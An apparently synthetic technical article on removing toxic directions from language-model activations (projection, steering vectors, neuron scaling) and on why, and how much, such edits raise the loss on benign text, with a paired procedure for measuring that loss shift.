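# How Removing Toxic Directions from a Language Model's Activations Affects Its Performance on Benign Text

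## Toxic directions and the edits that remove them

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It learns from very large collections of writing, some of which contain insults, slurs and threats, so it can produce them too. Researchers call such output toxic. Developers can reduce it by filtering the training data, training the model further on preferred answers, screening its output, or changing the numbers it computes while it runs. The last method is called an *activation edit*, a term that also covers changes to the model's weights that have the same effect. The edit removes or weakens a *toxic direction*, a direction in the model's internal space along which toxic and non-toxic text differ. Such edits take little compute and need little data, but they apply to every text the model processes and can make it worse at predicting benign text such as arithmetic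 problems, textbooks and novels.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT2-medium, the small model that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, took apart to study toxicity, each vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. Every layer adds to it. An attention module adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module adds something that it computes from the token's own vector. The running total is the *residual stream*:

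$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + a^{\ell} + o^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the attention output, and $o^{\ell}$ is the feed-forward output. An edit can target any of these three activations.

The feed-forward output is a weighted sum of vectors, $o = \sum_i m_i w_i$, with 4,096 terms in each layer of GPT2-medium. The vectors $w_i$ are fixed model weights, and the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $e_t$, and its unnormalised probability is $\exp(e_t \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the stream after the last layer. Adding a vector $u$ to $x$ therefore multiplies each token's unnormalised probability by $\exp(e_t \cdot u)$.

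Researchers can interpret a vector by listing the tokens it would promote most. When Lee and colleagues did this for GPT2-medium, they found feed-forward vectors whose top tokens were swear words, and one whose top tokens were "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense".

### Finding a toxic direction

Extraction methods assume that a concept such as toxicity corresponds to a direction or a small set of directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis). The support for this is mostly from experiments in which edits along such directions change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

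The simplest method takes a difference of averages. One runs toxic and non-toxic texts through the model, records the activations $h$ at a chosen layer, and subtracts one mean from the other, as Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write it:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{toxic}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{non-toxic}]$$

Researchers usually rescale $v$ to length one. The two sets of text can be tiny. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) gets a usable vector from one pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". The method's weakness is that $v$ captures any average difference between the two sets. If the toxic texts are also more informal or more often about politics, informality and politics become part of the direction.

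A second method trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from an activation whether the text is toxic, and uses the probe's weight vector as the direction. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on the Jigsaw dataset of 561,808 labelled comments, using the last layer's stream averaged over all tokens, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports probe accuracy over 91% on each of four models. (DPO, direct preference optimization, is a way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers.) High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about toxicity, but not that the model uses it when it writes, so both works also shifted activations along the probe vector and confirmed that toxicity changed.

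The third method, from *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024), starts with Wikipedia sentences, each paired with a machine-generated toxic counterpart. For each pair, it subtracts the non-toxic activation from the toxic one, which cancels most of the shared subject matter, and stacks the differences as rows of a matrix $T$. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in $T$, and keeps the top $k$ (two for GPT-2 and ten for larger models). These directions span a *toxic subspace*.

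In GPT-2, the first two singular vectors promoted swear words, but the third promoted "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement", and the fourth promoted "nation", "globalization" and "empire". A slightly larger $k$ would therefore have removed directions for ordinary topics. Uppaal and colleagues also had to take out the average non-toxic activation before the decomposition. That average promotes commas, "and" and "the", and removing it from the model made it produce nonsense.

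Swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels of a pair only flips the sign of a row in $T$, which leaves the singular vectors unchanged. This makes the method robust to labelling errors, but it also means that the decomposition does not determine which end of a direction is toxic. This ambiguity is a problem for edits that push activations along the direction, but not for edits that delete it.

The top direction also doesn't always concern toxicity. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure layer by layer in a small Qwen3 model. The middle layers mostly gave swear words, while the last layer gave "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". To address this, the paper pools candidate directions from all layers, keeps those whose top tokens overlap with a list of bad words, and builds one subspace from them.

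### Four edits

Let $h$ be an activation, $v$ a toxic direction of length one, and $h'$ the activation after the edit.

*Addition* shifts every activation by the same amount:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The edit strength $\alpha$ is negative when $v$ points towards toxicity. The shift does not depend on $h$, so it works like an extra constant in the network, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* calls a "virtual bias".

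*Projection* sets the component along $v$ to zero:

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v = (I - vv^\top)\,h$$

The size of the change now depends on how large that component was. For several mutually orthogonal directions, $vv^\top$ becomes $\sum_i v_i v_i^\top$.

*Mean-preserving projection* sets the component to its average on benign text, meaning text with no toxic content, instead of to zero:

$$h' = h - vv^\top (h - \mu)$$

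where $\mu$ is the mean activation on benign text.

These three edits can change the same token by very different amounts. Suppose benign text has an average component of 6 along $v$, toxic text averages 9, and one token on a textbook page has 5.5. Addition with $\alpha = -3$ takes that token to 2.5. Projection takes it to 0, a change of 5.5, which is larger than the gap of 3 between the toxic and benign averages. Mean-preserving projection takes it to 6, a change of 0.5. Each projection gives all tokens the same component along $v$, so both remove the difference between toxic and benign text in that direction.

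Zero is thus a somewhat arbitrary target and can be a bad one. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which studies the direction that governs whether a model refuses a request, points out that a projected activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, projection led to nonsense output.

*LEACE* (2023) derives the edit that makes a concept undetectable to any linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, this edit acts on $h - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean over the whole dataset and not over benign text alone, so it preserves that mean. The edit accounts for correlations between the components of the activations, so it is generally an oblique projection, which need not move each point straight towards the nearest allowed one. Gaintseva and colleagues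 prove that plain projection along the difference of means coincides with this optimum when the activations have zero mean and their components are uncorrelated with equal variance, conditions that real activations rarely meet.

*Scaling down selected neurons* works on single units of the network instead of on a direction that mixes many of them:

$$z_m' = \alpha_m z_m, \qquad \alpha_m = 1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_m - 0.5)$$

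*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) presents AurA, a method that reduces each neuron's output according to how well the neuron detects toxic text. Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences through a model and recorded each neuron's highest response $z_m$ to each sentence. A neuron's AUROC is the probability that it responds more strongly to a randomly chosen toxic sentence than to a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron at 0.5 (chance) or below keeps its full output, one at 0.75 loses half, and one at 1 is set to zero. Because the AUROC determines the size of each reduction, there is no edit strength to tune.

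### Weight edits that are also activation edits

Some of the best-known detoxification methods change a model's weights and leave its running code alone. Many of them are nevertheless activation edits. A feed-forward module ends with a matrix multiplication, $o = Wm$, where the columns of $W$ are the fixed vectors $w_i$ and $m$ holds their coefficients. Replace $W$ with $(I - vv^\top)W$, and for any input the module's output becomes

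$$\big[(I - vv^\top)W\big]\,m = (I - vv^\top)(Wm) = (I - vv^\top)\,o$$

which is the projected output. The two edits agree on every token of every text, so they must have the same side effects. If the module also adds a constant $b$, the edit has to project $b$ as well. The mean-preserving version needs one more constant, $vv^\top\mu$, with $\mu$ now the module's average output on benign text.

Uppaal et al. and Duan et al. both edit feed-forward weights in this way. AurA can also be applied as a weight edit, by multiplying the neuron's row of the weight matrix, and its entry in $b$, by $\alpha_m$. The practical advantage of editing weights is that the model runs as fast as before. Training methods such as DPO also change weights, but their changes are not generally equivalent to a fixed projection, so the identity above does not cover them.

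The identity applies to one module's output, not the whole residual stream. The initial token vectors and the attention modules also add to the stream, and a feed-forward edit doesn't remove any component along $v$ that they contribute. In GPT-2, for example, Uppaal and colleagues edit only the feed-forward modules from layer 11 upwards. Matching a projection of the full stream at every layer would require projecting every matrix that adds to it. Some models also rescale a module's output before adding it to the stream, which can restore part of what the projection removed.

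### Loss, perplexity and toxicity scores

Loss measures how well a model predicts a text that already exists. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, in nats per token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

If a model gives the three tokens of the text "plants absorb light" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, their negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.303. The loss is the average of these, 1.461. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{1.461} = 4.31$, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.31 equally likely tokens.

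Suppose an edit halves the probability of "light" to 0.05 and changes nothing else. The loss rises to 1.692 and the perplexity to 5.43. The *loss shift*, which is the loss after the edit minus the loss before it, is 0.231 nats. A loss shift corresponds to a ratio of perplexities, so one extra point of perplexity is a much larger loss shift for a model that starts at 6 than for one that starts at 30.

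Toxicity needs a different kind of test because it concerns what the model writes. The usual one comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which drew 100,000 sentences from a large collection of web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and a classifier scores the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1. The scores are summarized as the average of each prompt's highest score and the share of prompts with at least one continuation at 0.5 or above. For unedited GPT-2, that share was 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones.

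Later work measures toxicity in different ways. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) adds a plain average over all continuations, and *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes the fraction of continuations that count as toxic. Lee and colleagues, like several groups after them, use only a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts that provoke extremely toxic output. Scores from different variants are not comparable.

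The classifier matters as much as the prompts. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API, a Google service that counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that others would probably quit the conversation. They acknowledge that such detectors rely on individual words and overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. Perspective API will run only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, so many published scores will soon be impossible to recompute. Some groups had already switched to open classifiers. Suau and colleagues used one whose agreement with Perspective was good but far from complete (Cohen's kappa, which corrects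 for chance agreement, was 0.66), and Uppaal and colleagues used Detoxify.

### The same edit on a textbook page

None of the four formulas tests whether the text is toxic. Suppose a developer projects out a toxic direction and a student then gives the model a textbook page on photosynthesis. The edit deletes the activation's component along $v$ at every token in every edited layer, and the later layers compute their predictions from the altered vector. If benign text has such a component and the later layers rely on it, the probabilities of "chlorophyll" and "light" will change and are likely to fall on average, because training fitted those layers to unedited activations. The loss on the page would reflect this change, but a toxicity score would not, because it is computed only from the model's continuations of short web prompts.

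## Why removing a toxic direction changes the loss on other text

A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, relates the change in loss on a text to how far an edit moves the activations and how strongly the later layers respond. It explains why the loss tends to rise on ordinary text but can fall on particular kinds of text, and why two edits along the same toxic direction can raise the loss by amounts that differ several-fold.

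### Slope and curvature

Let $\delta = h' - h$ be the *displacement*, the change that an edit makes to the activation at one token. For small displacements the loss shift on a text is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \mathbb{E}[g^\top \delta] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^\top H \delta]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the tokens of the text. The gradient $g$ is the slope of the text's total loss with respect to each number in the activation, and the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, or curvature. Both include effects on later tokens, whose predictions depend on the edited activation through attention. The formula leaves out interactions between displacements at different tokens.

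The first-order term can be positive or negative. The second-order term is nearly always a cost, for a reason that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, work out from the model's own computation. They measure how far an edit moves the model's prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and show that for small displacements it is

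$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the final layer's activation responds to small changes in $h$. The matrix $F$ is the covariance of the tokens' output vectors $e_t$, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. It is large when the model spreads its probability over tokens with very different output vectors, and close to zero when one token has almost all the probability. Because $F$ is a covariance matrix, it is positive semidefinite, and so is $G$.

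In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) split the curvature $H$ into $G$ and a remainder that comes from the curvature of the later layers. The remainder can have either sign, but they expect $G$ to dominate in most cases.

They also estimated how much the curvature depends on direction in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the most curved direction had 50 to 3,727 times the curvature of the flattest one they found. For their toxicity task, the ratio ranged from 51 to 1,242. Their loss was the negative log-probability of one chosen word at the start of a reply, averaged over 12 prompts, so these ratios may not hold for the loss on a textbook. Still, the ratios make it unsafe to assume that displacements of equal length change the loss equally.

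### When the first-order term averages to zero

Take a feed-forward module without a constant, $o = Wm$. Projecting its output changes the weights by $\Delta W = -vv^\top W$, so the displacement is $\delta = \Delta W\, m$. The first-order term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[g^\top \Delta W\, m] = \big\langle\, \mathbb{E}[g\,m^\top],\ \Delta W \,\big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The matrix $\mathbb{E}[g\,m^\top]$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, which training uses to decide how to adjust the weights. At a training optimum this gradient is zero on the training distribution. No small change to $W$ can then raise or lower the average loss to first order, and the removal of a toxic direction is one such change.

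The losses of individual tokens still shift, some up and some down. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) describes the same cancellation for quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, and therefore measures either the mean square of the per-token shifts or the second-order term. Under its approximation, which replaces the curvature with $gg^\top$, the second-order term equals half the mean square of the first-order shifts. An average rise of 0.05 nats would then correspond to typical shifts of about 0.3 nats on individual tokens.

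The cancellation depends on several conditions.

The argument applies only to edits that correspond to a change in weights that training could have made. Addition corresponds to a change in the module's constant $b$. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) treats $b$ as one more column of weights acting on a constant input. If the model has a trained $b$, the argument covers addition and mean-preserving projection as well as plain projection of the module's output. Many recent models have no such constants in their feed-forward modules. In these models, the argument still covers plain projection, but not addition or the constant $vv^\top\mu$ in mean-preserving projection. Both can have a non-zero first-order term even in a perfectly trained model. The argument also doesn't cover projection of the whole residual stream at a single layer.

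The model also has to be at a point where the gradient is zero, such as an optimum. Dixon and colleagues describe modern networks as typically "neither optimal nor stationary". *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), which presents a method for deleting weights, starts by assuming that the first-order term is zero but adds corrections because in practice it may not be. A penalty on large weights, which many training runs include, also leaves the loss with a nonzero gradient. If training minimises the loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$, the gradient of the loss alone at the optimum is $-\lambda W$, and projecting out $v$ gives a first-order rise of $\lambda \lVert v^\top W\rVert^2$.

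The argument is weaker still for fine-tuned models. A chat model has had more training on conversations or preferred answers, often with an objective other than next-token loss. Its weights are no longer at an optimum for web pages and books, so the first-order term on that text may be large.

Finally, the average has to cover the whole training distribution. On one part of it, such as maths problems, the first-order term can be positive or negative, as long as the other parts balance it. Suppose maths makes up 5% of the training tokens, and an edit has a first-order effect of +0.019 nats on maths and −0.001 nats on everything else. The weighted average is zero. If the second-order term is 0.01 nats throughout, the loss rises by 0.029 nats on maths and by 0.009 nats on the rest. If the signs of the first-order effects are reversed, the loss on maths falls by 0.009 nats. A lower loss on maths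 after a safety edit is therefore not evidence that the measurement is faulty.

The sign of the first-order change in loss depends on how the model's probabilities compare with the real frequencies of tokens in that kind of text. If they matched in every context, the first-order change would be zero on maths text too, because correct probabilities minimise the average loss. If the model gives the right tokens too little probability, an edit that happens to raise that probability lowers the loss.

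The first-order changes in loss must also balance between toxic and benign text. Suppose toxic text makes up 1% of the training data, and removing the toxic direction raises the loss on it by 0.3 nats to first order. To first order, the loss on the other 99%, the benign text, must then fall by about 0.003 nats on average. The second-order increase in loss can easily exceed this small benefit.

### How far each edit moves benign text

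All three edits along $v$ have a displacement of the form $\delta = s\,v$, where the number $s$ may differ from token to token. If the curvature along the direction, $c = v^\top H v$, is about the same at every token, the second-order cost is

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c\, \mathbb{E}[s^2]$$

The edits differ only in the mean squared displacement, $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$. Projection removes the whole component, so $s = -v^\top h$ and

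$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \mathbb{E}[(v^\top h)^2] = v^\top\, \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]\, v = v^\top S v$$

Here $S = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ is the *second-moment matrix* of activations on benign text. The quantity $v^\top S v$ is the mean square of $v^\top h$, the activation's component along $v$, and equals $(v^\top\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v^\top h)$. Mean-preserving projection has $s = -v^\top(h-\mu)$, so its mean squared displacement is just the variance term. Addition has $s = \alpha$ at every token, so its mean squared displacement is $\alpha^2$ for any text.

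Suppose benign text has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 along $v$, and the curvature $c$ is 0.02.

| Edit | Mean squared displacement | In the example | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | $v^\top S v$ | $2^2 + 1 = 5$ | 0.05 nats |
| Mean-preserving projection | $\mathrm{Var}(v^\top h)$ | 1 | 0.01 nats |
| Addition of strength 3 | $\alpha^2$ | $3^2 = 9$ | 0.09 nats |

These correspond to perplexity increases of about 5%, 1% and 9%. Addition raises the loss less than projection does when its strength is below $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, and more when its strength is above that. The table compares only the increases in loss, and the three edits may reduce toxicity by different amounts.

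Most of the loss increase from projection here comes from moving the average to zero. If the mean were 6, the mean squared displacement would be 37 for projection and still 1 for the mean-preserving version. The mean squared displacements from removing mutually orthogonal directions add up, so removing a larger toxic subspace moves the activations on benign text further. AurA reduces a neuron's output $z_m$ to $\alpha_m z_m$, which gives a mean squared displacement of $(1-\alpha_m)^2\,\mathbb{E}[z_m^2]$. Halving a neuron's output therefore causes a quarter of the second-order loss increase that switching it off does.

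The example sets the first-order term to zero, treats curvature as the same for every token, and ignores interactions between tokens. The loss rises more than the formula gives if the tokens with the largest components along the toxic direction are also those at which the later layers are most sensitive. Interactions between tokens can accumulate over a long text under addition, because it shifts every token's activation the same way. They partly cancel under mean-preserving projection, which shifts some activations up and others down along the direction.

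Adding a vector raises the loss in proportion to the square of the edit's strength, and *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) predicts a similar relationship for correct answers rather than loss on a fixed text. In its theory, the wanted behaviour increases in proportion to the length of the added vector, while the probability of answering general questions correctly falls with the square of that length, as long as the vector is short. Its experiments on question answering and coding show the predicted decline. Under this theory, halving the strength of a weak edit would halve the benefit and reduce the drop in accuracy by three quarters.

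The expansion fails for large displacements. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) tried to obtain a toxicity direction by subtracting the activations of a model that did not write toxic text from those of a model that did. Removing this direction made the output unintelligible. The subtraction captures every difference between the two models, so removing the resulting direction can move activations too far for the slope and curvature at the starting point to predict the change in loss.

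### Why benign text uses a toxic direction

Benign text usually has a component along $v$, for several reasons.

Toxic text shares features with other text. Duan and colleagues extracted a direction from layer 21 of their small Qwen3 model whose top tokens include "kinda" and "gotta" alongside swear words. The layer 7 list includes "kidding", "yum" and "stuff". These words mark informal speech, which is common in the dialogue of novels. One of the model's toxicity-aligned feed-forward vectors also promotes an anatomical adjective that a medical textbook would use. Anger and negation are probably shared too, since many insults are angry and many deny that someone has a good quality, but these token lists give no direct evidence of either.

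Removing a toxic direction can also change the loss on formal text. If the direction separates informal from formal writing, a textbook page may have a large negative component along it, and projection sets negative components to zero as well as positive ones. Duan and colleagues listed the tokens that toxic feed-forward vectors promote when their coefficients are negative, and found "pedia", "response", "assertFalse" (a command for testing software) and "qed" (the abbreviation that ends a proof). Such short lists are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that these vectors help the model predict technical text when their coefficients are negative.

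A second reason is *superposition*, the hypothesis that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to one another, and each overlaps slightly with many others. If an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i c_i f_i$, its component along the toxic direction is

$$v^\top h = \sum_i c_i\,(v^\top f_i)$$

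GPT2-medium's activations have 1,024 dimensions, and two unrelated unit vectors in a space of that size typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.03$. A feature unrelated to toxicity but with a coefficient of 32 therefore adds or subtracts about 1 along $v$. Unrelated features contribute to any direction in this way, which is consistent with Duan and colleagues' finding that projecting out random subspaces also raised perplexity. Related features may overlap much more than chance, since training can place their directions close together.

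Superposition also affects edits to single neurons. Dixon and colleagues note that one neuron may respond to several concepts, so reducing its output weakens all of them. Conversely, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found no small group of coordinates that carried toxicity. They trained a toxicity probe on layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, and its weights were spread over many dimensions, with positive and negative values up to about 0.45 in magnitude.

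The estimate of $v$ may also be inaccurate because it comes from a limited number of texts. Duan and colleagues treat each feed-forward output as a sum of common function words, toxic content, context and noise. Subtracting the outputs for a pair of texts cancels their shared context but leaves the noise from both. In layers that represent toxicity only weakly, this noise can dominate. They use this to explain why the last layer's top direction corresponds to non-toxic tokens.

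The noise is largest along the directions where activations vary most, because the sampling variance of an average along any direction is the variance of the data along it divided by the number of examples. Errors therefore tend to tilt the estimate towards directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Dixon and colleagues add that a few tokens can dominate such averages.

Results from Uppaal and colleagues suggest that noise is a smaller problem. They obtained directions with similar top tokens from a different portion of their data, which suggests that their estimates are fairly stable in the layers they examined. They also found that as few as 50 datapoints were enough to reduce toxicity significantly, but this is weaker evidence about benign text. Toxicity falls as long as the estimated direction overlaps enough with the true one, whereas the loss on a textbook also depends on whatever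 else is in the estimate.

A direction that is accurate at one layer may be wrong at another. When Atil and colleagues compared probes from different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes from neighbouring layers were moderately similar, and those from late layers were more similar to each other than those from early layers. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of a direction's squared length lies along the other layer's direction, so using one layer's direction at the other would mostly remove something other than that layer's toxic direction.

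Duan and colleagues conclude instead that toxic directions are shared across layers. In their Qwen3 model, the directions from layers 20 and 21 were nearly identical, though other pairs were much less alike. When they added a middle-layer direction, multiplied by 100, to the average activations of the first and last layers, swear words appeared among the top tokens. This test is weak evidence of sharing because the mapping from activations to tokens is linear, so a large enough multiple of any direction brings that direction's tokens to the top, whether or not the layer normally uses it.

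The two comparisons also use different kinds of direction. A probe's weights depend on both the average difference between toxic and non-toxic text and the correlations between the components of an activation, so probes can change from layer to layer even if the average difference does not. It is unclear how much of the rotation that Atil and colleagues measured would appear in directions obtained by subtraction.

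### A measure of collateral damage

The expansion requires the curvature $H$, which is expensive to compute for a large model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a cheaper measure. They start from the idea that an edit should change the target feature and leave the activation's component along every other feature direction $f$ as it was. Their collateral damage is the expected squared change along these other features:

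$$\mathbb{E}_f[(f^\top\delta)^2] = \delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}_f[ff^\top]\, \delta$$

Nobody can list all of a model's features, so they replace $\mathbb{E}_f[ff^\top]$ with the second-moment matrix of activations on ordinary text. This gives

$$D = \delta^\top S\, \delta$$

They rescale every activation to length one, then estimate $S$ separately at each place where they edit the model, using 100,000 tokens of C4, a large collection of web pages.

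This measure uses $S$ in place of $H$, which assumes that a displacement does more harm along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The assumption is plausible because the model has had many chances to learn to use those directions, but it can fail because activations can vary widely along a direction that has little effect on the final prediction.

The matrix $S$ can change the ranking of edits only if they move activations in different directions. For edits that share a direction $v$, each displacement is $\delta = s\,v$ and the measure's average is $\mathbb{E}[s^2]\,(v^\top S v)$, so $S$ multiplies every $\mathbb{E}[s^2]$ by the same factor. Leaving the rescaling aside, the three edits in the example above would score 25, 5 and 45, which are the earlier values of 5, 1 and 9 multiplied by 5.

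Nguyen and colleagues tested the measure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with edits that change whether the model complies with harmful requests. They made the edits with plain addition and with their own steering algorithm, COAST, at a range of strengths. For each setting they averaged $D$ over all layers and activations, and measured the model's accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each, including a small version of GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems). The correlation between $D$ and accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark, and they conclude that $D$ reliably predicts the decline in performance.

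The correlation between $D$ and accuracy doesn't show that $S$ matters, because the settings differ in strength. A stronger edit increases $D$ and lowers accuracy, so the two would be strongly correlated even if $D$ contained no useful information about direction. For plain addition with fixed vectors and a displacement of $\alpha v$ at each layer, $D$ is a constant times $\alpha^2$. Replacing $S$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, changes that constant but not the correlation. Only comparing the two methods could show that $S$ matters, and the correlation mixes this comparison with differences in strength.

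A developer choosing between equally strong edits needs to know whether $D$ ranks them correctly. The paper's closest test of this compares COAST with spherical interpolation (Slerp), which rotates an activation towards a target direction. Both methods aim for the same final angle to the target, but COAST then adjusts the activation to lower $D$. Averaged over strengths and benchmarks, the difference in accuracy (COAST minus Slerp) was close to zero, at −0.25 points on Llama-3.1-8B, +0.33 on Llama-3.2-3B, −0.02 on Qwen2.5-14B and +0.29 on Gemma-2-9B.

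The maths problems are a partial exception, since COAST scored 0.29 to 2.28 points higher on them in all four models. With only 100 problems, a gain of one or two points is one or two more correct answers per run, so this is weak evidence at most. The comparison is not decisive evidence against the measure either, because COAST took a single adjustment step at each activation and the paper does not report how far $D$ fell. If it fell only slightly, accuracy would probably change little.

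The evidence is better for a measure based on the curvature itself. Wang and colleagues used edits to change the form of a verb that a model was about to write, for example from "run" to "runs". They adjusted the strength of each edit until the new form reached a set probability, so that all the edits had the same effect on their target. They then used the KL divergence to measure how much the probabilities of all unrelated tokens had changed. An edit that took $G$ into account changed these probabilities less than an otherwise similar edit that treated all directions alike. The median reduction was by a factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B, and the curvature-based edit did better in 70% to 87% of cases.

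The edits had equal effects on the target, so differences in strength cannot explain this result, although they can explain the correlation with $D$. The result supports the basic point of the expansion, that the damage an edit does depends on its direction as well as its size. But verb endings are a much narrower target than toxicity, and the experiment tested the prediction of a single next token rather than the loss over pages of text.

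## How to measure the loss shift on benign text

Measuring how much an edit changes the loss on a particular text takes only one pass each of the unedited and edited models over the same documents, without computing gradients or curvature. Accurate measurement is difficult because a shift worth knowing about may be only a hundredth of the loss itself, and careless choices in the set-up can change the loss by more than that.

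### The procedure

1. Freeze the edit. Fix its directions, layers, token positions and strength before looking at any result on the test text.
2. Choose benign documents that played no part in building the edit. This excludes the texts behind the toxic direction, the benign mean $\mu$ and the second-moment matrix $S$, as well as any text used to tune the strength.
3. Split each document into tokens once and run both models on these identical tokens.
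4. Record the loss of both models at every token.
5. Subtract the unedited model's loss from the edited model's, average the differences within each document, and then average over documents.
6. Report the result in nats with a standard error, and also as a perplexity ratio.

If $p_{d,i}$ and $q_{d,i}$ are the probabilities that the unedited and edited models give to the actual token $i$ of document $d$, then steps 4 and 5 amount to

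$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\big(\ln p_{d,i} - \ln q_{d,i}\big), \qquad \Delta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\Delta_d$$

where $n_d$ is the number of scored tokens in the document and $N$ the number of documents.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how compressing a model changes its predictions. Four of the compression methods needed calibration text, which came from the training split of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Two of the five test corpora came from the same split, so Felicio repeated the comparison with calibration text from C4.

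The third step uses *teacher forcing*, which means both models receive the document's real preceding tokens at every position, rather than tokens they generated. Their predictions then differ only because of the edit.

Suppose the average loss over 400 documents is 2.00 nats before the edit and 2.02 after it. Perplexity rises by 2.0%, from $e^{2.00} = 7.39$ to $e^{2.02} = 7.54$, a ratio of $e^{0.02} = 1.020$. If the per-document shifts $\Delta_d$ have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the standard error of their average is $0.05/\sqrt{400} = 0.0025$ nats. The 95% confidence interval for the average shift is about 0.015 to 0.025 nats, or a 1.5% to 2.5% increase in perplexity.

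Averaging the loss shift within each document and then across documents weights every document equally, while pooling all tokens gives longer documents more weight. If one document of 9,000 tokens shifts by 0.01 nats and nine documents of 1,000 tokens each shift by 0.03, the average over documents is 0.028 and the average over tokens is 0.020. Either can be the right summary, but the evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the results.

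### Paired differences, counted by document

Some documents are much harder to predict than others. If the losses of the 400 documents have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, each model's average loss has a standard error of 0.025. Treating the two averages as independent gives a standard error of 0.035 for their difference, which is too large to detect a shift of 0.02. The paired calculation above gives a standard error 14 times smaller on the same data.

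Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation between the two:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same items. Miller recommends pairing even for unrelated models, since they tend to do poorly on the same questions. The scores of an edited model and its original are far more strongly correlated, with $\rho$ at 0.995 in the example.

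Published measurements show gains of this size. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for an open-source program that runs language models, lists results for many compressed versions of Llama 3 8B. One of them, q6_K, has a perplexity of 6.253 ± 0.038, and its paired difference from the original model is 0.0217 ± 0.0019. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in q6_K's perplexity but nearly 12 times its own uncertainty.

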